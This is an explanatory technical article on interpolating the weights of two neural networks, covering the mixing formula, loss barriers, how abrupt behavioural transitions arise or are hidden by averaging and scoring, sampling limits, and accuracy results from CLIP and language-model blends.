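# Smooth and Abrupt Behavioural Change When Model Weights Are Interpolated

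## What it means to mix the weights of two models

Weight interpolation creates a new neural network by averaging the numbers inside two existing ones, with no further training. A short script reads two files of equal size, takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers and writes a third file, which runs like any other model. Developers use it to combine skills, to recover abilities that specialised training has damaged, or to strengthen or weaken a trait such as politeness. The practice is common. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, put the share of merged models on a popular leaderboard of open language models at roughly 30%.

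The proportions can take any value, so mixing produces a continuous series of models between the two originals. Abilities and traits could change gradually along the series or appear suddenly at some point. Which of these happens matters most when one original is an ordinary language model and reinforcement learning has given the other a stronger tendency to pursue goals.

### Weights, checkpoints and kinds of training

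A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment of training. Two checkpoints of the same model have the same number of weights in the same order, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other.

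*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes the usual sequence of training for language models. Pretraining comes first and adjusts the network's weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same way on a smaller, curated set of example answers. Preference training then uses comparisons in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically fits a separate reward model to those comparisons and trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

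Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards suits tasks where a program can test the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging*, contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on demonstrations. Demonstrations give a signal at every token but limit the model to what they cover. Reinforcement learning can go beyond them, but its reward is sparse and noisy.

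### The formula

Call the weights of the starting model θ₀ and those of the further-trained model θ₁. These two checkpoints are the endpoints. The blend is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α, the mixing coefficient, is the share of the second endpoint. At α = 0 the formula returns the starting model and at α = 1 the further-trained one. The values in between trace the interpolation path.

If a weight is 0.20 in the starting model and 0.30 after further training, blending with α = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25. With α = 1.5, the result is −0.5 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.35, which overshoots the trained value by half the change made in training. Using an α above 1 or below 0 is called extrapolation. The same calculation, with the same α, applies to every weight in the network.

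Rearranging the formula gives θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), which is the starting model plus α times the weight difference. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference a task vector, and scaled it, added it to other task vectors and subtracted it from models. Subtracting it from the starting model means extrapolating to negative α.

Many fine-tuned models already store the weight difference separately from the original weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that W = W₀ + BA. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, an adapter of rank 2 has 49,152 trainable numbers in place of about 151 million. The product BA is the weight difference, so running the model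 with W₀ + αBA interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights, and a "strength" slider on an adapter controls α. The slider has to scale the product, because halving both B and A leaves a quarter of BA. LoRA also uses the symbol α for a constant that scales the adapter during training. That constant is already part of the weight difference and is unrelated to the α used for mixing.

### Why a blend can fail

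Averaging the weights of two models does not generally average their outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, and the network applies nonlinear functions between layers.

The damage appears even in a toy network with one input x, two neurons in the middle and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values, each multiplied by an output weight. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network returns x. Swapping the two neurons changes both pairs to (−1, 1), but the network still returns x for every input. Averaging the weights of these two networks makes all four weights zero, so the averaged network always returns 0. If the second network's share of the blend is α, the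 blend returns (1 − 2α)²x, which shrinks to 0 at α = 1/2 and returns to x at α = 1.

In a real network, a layer of d neurons has d! possible orderings, and Crisostomi explains that independent training runs generally settle on different ones. So two networks may have learned nearly the same function and still have weights that do not correspond.

The usual measure of the damage is the loss barrier, the height of the bump in the loss along the interpolation path. Crisostomi defines it, for endpoints with about equal loss, as the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the endpoints. The equal-loss condition matters when one endpoint has had more training than the other. If the loss falls in a straight line from 2 to 1, the highest value is 2 and the average is 1.5, so the definition gives a barrier of 0.5 even though there is no bump. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization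 Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant that avoids this by comparing each blend's loss with the correspondingly weighted average of the two endpoint losses.

### Why a shared origin usually rescues it

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the straight line between them has a barrier of about zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two image classifiers must share for this to hold. They trained two copies of one network on the same images, in different random orders and with different random distortions. When they copied the network at its random starting weights, the blends between the two trained copies did no better than guessing, except in a small network for handwritten digits. When they copied it a little later in training, the barrier disappeared. The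 small ResNet-20 needed only the first 3% of training to be shared, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. So in all but the digit network, the copies had to share the early phase of training as well as the random start.

Pretraining provides that phase. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned image models twice from the same pretrained weights and found no barrier between the resulting models, while models trained from random weights had clear barriers between them. The fine-tuned models were also closer together. On one set of photographs, two of them were 193 units apart in weight space, compared with 815 for two models trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, though, the distances were 200 and 255, so distance is at best a rough guide to whether two models will blend.

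For language models, the clearest contrast comes from Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large once on positive film reviews and once on negative ones, and blends of the two models wrote about as fluently as the endpoints. They then took DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer model, and trained a second model of the same shape from scratch on web text. Blends of these two were useless at every mixing ratio they tried. Grammaticality scores peaked only at the two endpoints. Some blends produced more predictable text than the endpoints did, as measured by perplexity, but the phrases in that text were much less varied. This is collapse, a general loss of coherent output, rather than a change in one behaviour.

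Rofin and colleagues attribute the success of the first blend to the small difference between the two models' weights. Any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. For a smooth measure of behaviour f and a weight difference Δ, this gives f(θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)·Δ, so the change in f is roughly proportional to α. The DistilGPT-2 experiment is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the separately trained model was farther away and presumably also had its neurons in a different order, and either difference could have made the blend fail.

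Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can also have large barriers between them. Juneja and colleagues found such barriers between some pairs of text classifiers that they and others had fine-tuned from BERT, changing only the random seed. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models fell into two clusters, one of which relied on shared words regardless of sentence structure. These results may not carry over to other cases, for two reasons. The seed also set the starting weights of the final classifying layer, so the models did not start from exactly the same weights. The pairs were also separately fine-tuned models, rather than a model and its own further-trained version. When Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) blended models with their own further-trained versions in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, accuracy stayed high along the whole path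 in the image models they tested.

Preference training and reinforcement learning often include a penalty that holds the model's output probabilities near those of its starting point. This tends to keep the endpoints' weights close, but only indirectly, because the penalty acts on outputs. Some reinforcement learning runs leave it out.

### Two things that resemble weight mixing

One can also leave both models intact and mix their outputs. For each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate and turns these scores into probabilities. Output mixing runs both models, averages their logits in the proportion α and picks the next token from the result. Zhu and colleagues note that this doubles the time and memory needed. Output mixing is exactly equivalent to weight mixing only in special cases, such as when fine-tuning has changed only a linear last layer, as Wortsman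 and colleagues point out. In other cases the results can still be close. In the film-review experiments of Rofin and colleagues, steering by weights and steering by logits gave almost identical curves for coefficients between 0 and 1.

That agreement is unreliable, because even two ways of mixing outputs can give very different results. Gan and Zhu mixed the outputs of a small Qwen model with those of a supervised fine-tuned version, and counted how often the answers to 500 school mathematics problems followed the required template. With the fine-tuned model's share at 0.4, averaging logits gave 80.2% and averaging probabilities gave 5.2%. At 0.5, the figures were 89.2% and 75.0%. Both methods used the same two models and differed only in what they averaged. A steep rise under output mixing is therefore weak evidence about where a rise would occur under weight mixing.

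Interpolation can also be confused with the path that training took. Suppose training moves one weight from 0 to 1, then a second weight from 0 to 1. The checkpoint halfway through training is (1, 0), but the blend at α = 0.5 is (0.5, 0.5), a model that never existed during training. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that training does not follow the straight line, though they cite work suggesting that its path looks straighter at a larger scale. The difference matters in practice, as Wortsman and colleagues got better results from blending than from stopping fine-tuning at various points. A behaviour that appears at α = 0.3 need not have appeared 30% of the way through training.

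### Converting the papers' coefficients

Papers disagree about what their coefficient multiplies. The easiest to misread is the coefficient in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces ExPO, a method for pushing a preference-trained model further in the direction of its training. ExPO's coefficient is 0 at the trained model rather than at the starting model, so the range the paper searched, 0.1 to 0.5, corresponds to α = 1.1 to 1.5. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) can be misread for a different reason, because it blends models fine-tuned in opposite directions, such as polite and impolite.

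| Work | What its coefficient multiplies | Mixing coefficient α |
|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | The fine-tuned model | Same value |
| Ilharco and colleagues | The weight difference, added to the start | Same value; negative if subtracted |
| Zheng and colleagues | The weight difference, added to the trained model | 1 + their value |
| Frankle and colleagues | The first of two sibling networks | 1 − their value |
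| Rofin and colleagues, film reviews | The positive model (the paper's introduction has it the other way round) | Same value, with the negative model at 0 |
| Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis | The model with more of the trait | Same value, with its opposite at 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | The preference-trained side's logits | Same value, for outputs only |

When the endpoints are trained for opposite behaviours, α = 0 is a fine-tuned model, and the line between the endpoints generally does not pass through the base model they share. For example, the midpoint between a polite and an impolite model contains half of each adapter, so it differs from the model with no adapter.

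## What counts as a smooth or an abrupt change

A literal jump is almost impossible on an interpolation path. A language model computes the probability of each next token through a chain of continuous operations, so a small enough change in α changes every probability by an arbitrarily small amount. The main exception is mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to the few sub-networks with the highest scores. When two scores cross, the token goes to a different sub-network and the output can jump. In other models, "abrupt" has to mean that most of the change in a behaviour happens within a short range of α.

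### Measuring the width of a transition

A behaviour curve plots one measured behaviour, such as accuracy or refusal rate, against α. Its transition width is the stretch of α over which the behaviour goes from 10% to 90% of its total change. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests at α = 0 and 85% at α = 1. The total change is 80 percentage points, so the transition begins where the rate reaches 13% and ends where it reaches 77%. If those rates occur at α = 0.42 and α = 0.57, the width is 0.15.

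A straight line from one endpoint to the other has a width of 0.8, and a perfect step has a width of 0. No agreed cut-off separates gradual from abrupt, so reporting the width is more useful than labelling the change. The definition suits curves that move in one direction. A behaviour that rises and then falls needs separate widths for the rise and the fall.

The width also depends on how far apart the endpoints are, because α measures a fraction of the path. For example, suppose a transition runs from α = 0.6 to α = 0.8 and is complete by α = 1. If the second endpoint is replaced with a model twice as far along the same line, the blends at 0.6 and 0.8 move to 0.3 and 0.4. The width halves from 0.2 to 0.1, although the blends themselves are unchanged. Longer training often moves the weights further, which alone can make a transition look sharper. Multiplying the width by the distance between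 the endpoints removes this effect. Comparisons between different pairs of models are still rough, because moving the same distance in weight space can change behaviour a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another.

### How steady inner change gives a steep curve

If a model must answer "Yes" or "No" and p is the probability of "Yes", the log-odds of "Yes" are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 when the two answers are equally likely, about 2.2 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when p is 99%. When each answer is a single token, the log-odds equal the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

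Suppose the log-odds rise in a straight line along the path:

log-odds(α) = s(α − α\*)

Here s is the slope, which is also the total change in log-odds between the endpoints, and α\* is the point where the two answers are equally likely. Solving for p gives an S-shaped curve:

p(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(α − α\*)))

The probability reaches 10% when the log-odds are −ln 9, or about −2.197, and 90% when they are +2.197. The log-odds have to travel 4.39 between those points, so the transition width is about 4.39/s. That gives 0.55 for s = 8 and 0.11 for s = 40. (The formula assumes that p runs practically all the way from 0 to 1. With s = 8 and α\* = 0.5, the endpoints are at 1.8% and 98.2%, and the width measured between them is 0.51.)

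The log-odds change at a constant rate in both cases. With s = 40 and α\* = 0.5, they rise by 4 for every 0.1 increase in α. The probability is 1.8% at α = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 98.2% at 0.6. Outside that range, the log-odds keep changing at the same rate, but the probability changes little because it is already close to 0% or 100%.

A narrow transition may therefore mean only that the two endpoints strongly favour opposite answers. In the example with s = 40, the probability of the less likely answer at each endpoint is about two in a billion. The starting log-odds also affect where the transition falls. If the log-odds go from −30 to +10, the slope is still 40 but the crossing moves to α = 0.75.

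Some evidence supports the assumption of a straight line. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) blended pairs of models finetuned on different tasks from the same pretrained checkpoint. At each layer, the blend's internal values nearly matched the average of the two models' values, weighted the same way. At the output layer, such a match makes the logits, and so the log-odds, roughly linear in α.

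Zhou and colleagues also showed that, apart from higher-order terms, the departure from a straight line is at most α(1 − α)λd²/2, where d is the distance between the endpoints' weights and λ is an upper limit on how sharply the output curves as the weights change. The bound is largest at α = 0.5 and quadruples when the distance doubles. Their experiments used image networks and T5, an older text model, and they left a thorough study of large language models to later work.

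The S-shape appears clearly in a language model when its activations, rather than its weights, are changed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) added a vector to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at varying strengths. They asked whether the model would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The log-odds of the persona's answer were close to linear in the strength, so the probability followed an S-curve. This pattern held for strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two others, but broke down when the steering became too strong.

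Example answers in the prompt added a separate shift to the log-odds. More examples moved the crossing point without changing the slope, so a small change in either the prompt or the steering could switch the model from one answer to the other. A formula that added the two effects predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula to averages over many questions, and their result is only an analogy for weight mixing.

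### Always taking the likeliest token

Many evaluations make the model pick the most probable token every time so that results are repeatable. With two options, the measured behaviour then flips from 0% to 100% exactly at α\*, whether the slope is 0.5 or 40. Such a sweep on a single prompt can locate the crossing but cannot show how gradual the change was.

Sampling temperatures between 0 and 1 narrow the curve. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so the slope becomes s/T and the width becomes 4.39T/s. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the width, and a temperature of 0 gives the step. A flip at one token can also change the whole answer if that token determines the response mode, for instance by opening a long passage of explicit reasoning.

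A related effect can appear during training. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned five models on ten hand-picked sentences whose correct last word had a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". They scored the model's preference between the two words after every training step, and for some sentences most of the change in the score came in a single step. The jumps persisted when they trained with LoRA and kept the vectors that represent the words fixed, so rearranging those vectors could not have caused them. They attribute the jumps to the way logits are converted into probabilities. That is plausible, but other layers were still learning, and the experiment does not rule out a fast change in those layers.

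They also describe the opposite failure, in which the correct word gains probability throughout training but never becomes more likely than the competing word. A test that measures only which token is most likely would show no change.

### Tasks that need every step right

A curve can also be steep because probabilities multiply. If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and all of them must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 1% relative increase in p then raises pⁿ by about n%.

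Suppose per-step success rises linearly with α, as p = 0.80 + 0.19α. The last column of the table gives the task length at which the whole-task success rate drops to one half, ln 0.5 / ln p.

| α | Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.0000000002 | 3 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.895 | 0.11 | 0.000015 | 6 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.952 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 14 steps |
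| 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 69 steps |

The 20-step curve starts late but is not very abrupt, with a transition width of 0.51. At 100 steps the width falls to 0.11, the same as for log-odds with a slope of 40, and nearly all of the rise comes after α = 0.88. Compounding tends to narrow a transition and move it towards the better endpoint.

Real tasks fit this model only loosely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the relation between step accuracy and task length under the same assumptions, that steps are independent and equally hard and that errors cannot be repaired. Its experiments show that language models' step accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, and that models may correct their mistakes. A language model that corrects its errors will do better at low α than in the table, which flattens the curve. If accuracy falls as the task goes on, long tasks become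 harder still.

### Averages that hide switches

Averaging over prompts can make abrupt changes look smooth. Suppose each prompt in a test set switches from one behaviour to another at its own value of α. The average curve at any α is the share of prompts that have switched. If the switching points are evenly spread along the path, the average is a straight line with a width of 0.8, even though no single prompt changes gradually. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the width is about 2.56σ. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives a width of 0.51, the same as if every prompt followed an identical smooth curve with s = 8.

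An average of 50% at some α can mean that every prompt produces the behaviour half the time, or that half the prompts always produce it and the rest never do. Sampling many responses to each prompt distinguishes the two cases. The average can also stay the same as α changes while the model starts solving some problems and stops solving others.

The same ambiguity arises in research on larger models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks learn many small, discrete skills, and that loss falls smoothly with model size because it averages over these separate jumps. In toy datasets built to have this structure, many sudden gains did produce smooth curves.

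Averages over training runs can hide switches too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many network sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean score rose more gradually. The share of successful runs also rose gradually, apart from an early jump when the networks gained a third layer. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of loss.

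Each training run defines its own interpolation path, and a narrow transition may fall at a different place on each path. Pooling the runs could then make these transitions look like one wide transition. A sweep is therefore easier to interpret if its curves are available separately for each prompt and each run.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, several groups reported that some abilities were missing in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones, and these became known as "emergent abilities". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sudden gains came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only when every token is right, accuracy is roughly p^L, which can stay near zero while p improves steadily.

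To test this, they scored the same outputs in two ways. The accuracy of GPT-3 models at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones rose sharply at the largest sizes, but the improvement was smooth when they counted wrong tokens instead. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models answered above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability, which is the step function from the likeliest-token case.

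A scoring rule can also make smooth improvement look abrupt. A family of networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score Z changes smoothly but a benchmark reports only the probability that Z exceeds a threshold τ.

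Some thresholds, however, remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through pretraining and found that results on two multiple-choice exams began to improve sharply once the loss fell below a certain value. The turning point was the same for accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is a squared error on the probabilities. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic well. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say their results do not rule out genuine emergent abilities.

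Others accept the mathematics but dispute its importance. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, notes that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is of little use even if a metric gives it partial credit. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning is like many hurdles in a row, because each step has to succeed.

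This reply is right about consequences. In the 100-step example, a tester who tries the blend at α = 0.8 will see about 7 successes in 1,000 attempts, while the model at α = 1 succeeds about 366 times. If the task is harmful, the jump is just as dangerous even though its cause is smooth. Because the cause is smooth, however, a tester who had measured success per step at two or three values of α could have forecast the rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict all-or-nothing scores. Berti and colleagues now list several forecasting methods that attempt it.

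A direct check on an interpolation path is to plot the log-odds, or the success per step, next to the behaviour. If the underlying measure is a straight line, the steepness comes from the scoring or the compounding. If it bends at the same α as the behaviour, the change inside the model also sped up there. Even a bend is only weak evidence about the mechanism. Berti and colleagues report an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, is enough to determine whether a network has reorganised internally, because that requires finding the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

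### What a sweep can resolve

Critics of emergence have argued that the jumps would disappear if one could test enough model sizes. Wei answers that models at such finely spaced sizes do not exist in practice. Interpolation avoids this problem because blends need no training, so a researcher who suspects an abrupt change can add as many points as the testing budget allows.

The grid spacing limits what a sweep can show. If a behaviour has made less than 10% of its change at one grid point and more than 90% at the next, the width is somewhere between zero and the grid spacing. A sweep will also miss a behaviour that appears and disappears between two grid points.

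*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports "sharp phase transitions" from a grid too coarse to rule out a gradual change. The experiment varied the strength of a LoRA adapter that pulls generated portraits towards one particular face. It used five strengths, 0.25 apart, and three random seeds, for 15 images in all. The paper reports that outputs switched between strengths of 0.50 and 0.75, but a smooth S-curve with a width of about 0.2 could look the same on that grid. One seed gave a face with mixed features at 0.50, as a gradual change would. Halving the interval between 0.50 and 0.75 six times would have reduced the spacing there to 0.004.

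Summary scores can also depend on the grid. The emergence score used by Schaeffer and colleagues divides a curve's total range by the typical change between neighbouring points. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's group treated scores above 100 as emergent. A straight line scores 4 when measured at 5 evenly spaced values of α, and 100 when measured at 101. The score made some sense for a handful of model sizes, but it can't be used to compare sweeps with different grids.

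Comparing whole distributions of text can help decide where to add points. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) detects abrupt changes by computing a statistical distance between a model's outputs at different settings, without choosing a behaviour in advance. If this distance were computed between neighbouring values of α, a peak would mark a stretch worth a finer sweep, though it would not identify which behaviour had changed.

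The number of samples at each point also limits how small a jump a study can reliably detect. A rate near 50% measured on 50 independent samples has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 10. Even if the underlying rate stays the same, about one pair of neighbouring points in twenty will differ by 20 points or more. A study that tracks 100 behaviours over 11 values of α has 1,000 such pairs and will probably show dozens of false jumps. Taking a second set of samples at the same two points will expose most of them.

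A sample can also miss a rare behaviour entirely. If a behaviour never occurs in n samples, its true rate p can still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. This "rule of three" comes from setting the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. Zero cases in 100 samples is compatible with a rate of 3%, and zero in 1,000 with 0.3%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment is harmless.

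In a sweep, small samples make a transition look later and sharper than it is. In the example with s = 40, the behaviour occurs 1.8% of the time at α = 0.4, so a test with 100 samples will miss it about one time in six. At α = 0.3 it occurs 0.03% of the time, and the same test will almost always miss it. When a behaviour depends on only a few tokens, reading their probabilities directly avoids the problem, because even an answer the model would give once in a million attempts has a measurable probability.

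For longer behaviours, only more samples will help, and they need to cover many prompts. A thousand samples from ten prompts can bound the behaviour's rate on those ten, but the model's behaviour on an eleventh may switch at a much lower α.

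## Accuracy and problem-solving ability along the path

Researchers have measured accuracy along interpolation paths more often than any other behaviour. Accuracy usually changes gradually between a model and its further-trained version, and many blends score higher than both of the models they come from.

### The CLIP experiments

The founding study, by Wortsman and colleagues, introduced a method called WiSE-FT. They started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without further training ("zero-shot") by checking which caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits best. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, improves its accuracy on that collection but can lower it on images that show the same kinds of object differently. The study used five datasets of such images, including paintings and sculptures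 (ImageNet-R), sketches, and photographs that an older network had misclassified (ImageNet-A).

Blending removed most of this trade-off. On ImageNet, the main CLIP model scored 76.6% before fine-tuning, 86.2% after it and 86.8% at α = 0.5. Its average on the shifted datasets was 73.3% before fine-tuning, 68.6% after it and 76.9% at α = 0.5. Earlier methods scored 4 to 6 points lower under shift. The table shows eight of the 21 values of α tested.

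| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted datasets (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

These curves are smooth at the sweep's resolution of 0.05. Neighbouring blends never differ by more than 2.3 points on any of the six datasets. The transition width is about 0.36 for the rise on ImageNet and about 0.44 for the fall on ImageNet-A.

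The exact value of α seemed to matter little for the average of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted datasets, but it mattered more on individual datasets. Across two CLIP models and two ways of fine-tuning them, the best α beat α = 0.5 by only 0 to 0.4 points on this average, partly because gains on one side offset losses on the other. ImageNet accuracy peaks at α = 0.60 to 0.70, while ImageNet-A accuracy peaks at 0.25 to 0.35. For the smaller CLIP model, α = 0.5 scored 2.4 points below the best α on ImageNet-A. The gap was larger on YTBB-Robust, a test built from video frames, where α = 0.5 gave 89.7% and the best α gave 96.0%.

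### Why a blend can beat both endpoints

The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer, so that mixing weights is the same as mixing outputs. Both models compute the same features g(x) from an image x and multiply them by different weights, W₀ and W₁. The blend's class scores are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

Let m₀ and m₁ be the correct class's lead over a rival class in the two models. The blend's lead is (1 − α)m₀ + αm₁. Suppose the leads on one photograph are 4 and −1. The blend's lead is then 4 − 5α, so it answers correctly while α is below 0.8. If the leads on another photograph are −1 and 4, the blend answers correctly once α is above 0.2. Accuracy on the two photographs therefore rises from 50% to 100% at α = 0.2 and falls back to 50% at α = 0.8, although the scores change linearly with α.

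A blend can classify an image correctly when both endpoints get it wrong. Suppose that, for an image of a lemon, the scores for lemon, orange and tennis ball are (3, 4, 0) in one model and (3, 0, 4) in the other. The midpoint's scores are then (3, 2, 2), and lemon wins. In the last-layer case, if both endpoints classify an image correctly, the correct class has the highest score at every α between them.

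The gain depends on each model being more confident where it is right. If each model put the correct class ahead by 1 on the photograph it got right and behind by 4 on the one it got wrong, the midpoint would get both wrong. Wortsman and colleagues checked this on CLIP models, fine-tuning only the last layer. The zero-shot model's top class had a larger lead than the fine-tuned model's on the shifted datasets and a smaller one on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the shifted datasets was 73.4% and 72.6% at the endpoints and 75.9% at α = 0.5.

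No such proof covers a network in which every layer has changed. What the CLIP experiments show for that case is empirical: on all six datasets, every blend did at least as well as a straight line drawn between the two endpoint accuracies. (One could reach that line without blending, by tossing a weighted coin for each image to decide which model answers.)

Averaging of outputs probably doesn't fully explain the accuracy gain in full networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of wide image classifiers separately and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. Moving the first network's weights 10% of the way towards the second's raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving them the same distance in a random direction changed nothing. The blend's corrected answers matched the second network's about as often as they matched those of an unrelated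 third network, which suggests that the gain didn't come from the second network's knowledge. Mixing the outputs of fully trained pairs also worked better than mixing their weights, with 95.8% accuracy compared with 95.2%. The gain from mixing weights is tiny and comes from networks with no shared training, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is between a model and its fine-tuned version.

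Some paths also perform poorly in the middle. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) reports a ridge of high loss between two models that learn from a sequence of datasets. Fitting a single mixing coefficient to the data left the blend on this ridge, with a loss of 3.49 compared with 3.66 for a fixed blend.

### Language models and narrow skills

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) blended pretrained language models with their official instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. Their main results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line blends also improved on the endpoints.

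On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 42.4% before instruction tuning and 39.8% after. The best blend scored more than 4 points above the tuned model, which also put it above the untuned one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Llama-3.1-8B endpoints scored 31.5% and 29.1%, and the blend at α = 0.7 scored 33.0%. Along the path, the larger Gemma models' MMLU-Pro accuracy rose smoothly to a single peak and then fell, while that of smaller models could be more erratic.

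Erratic curves may be mostly noise. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) gives the average score of a very small language model on six tasks at six values of α:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 41.41 | 41.38 | 41.47 | 41.33 | 41.50 | 41.37 |

The blend at α = 0.875 scores higher than both endpoints, but all six scores fall within 0.17 points of each other, and the paper calls the difference too small to establish a general benefit. If the scores differed only by independent noise, one of the four blends would still score highest two times in three. Showing that a blend beats its endpoints requires either a margin well above the noise or a fresh test set for the chosen α.

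Narrow skills can improve at a different rate from general accuracy. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, blended a general fine-tuned version of Laya with each of four specialists, which were each trained on one extra kind of example. Laya is a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions in a single pass and writes no text. If gains were proportional to α, the midpoint blend (α = 0.5) would show half of each specialist's gain. The actual shares were 77% for choosing an option by its description when its name was misleading, 83% for sorting personnel requests, 75% for ignoring long stretches of filler and 33% for resisting planted instructions.

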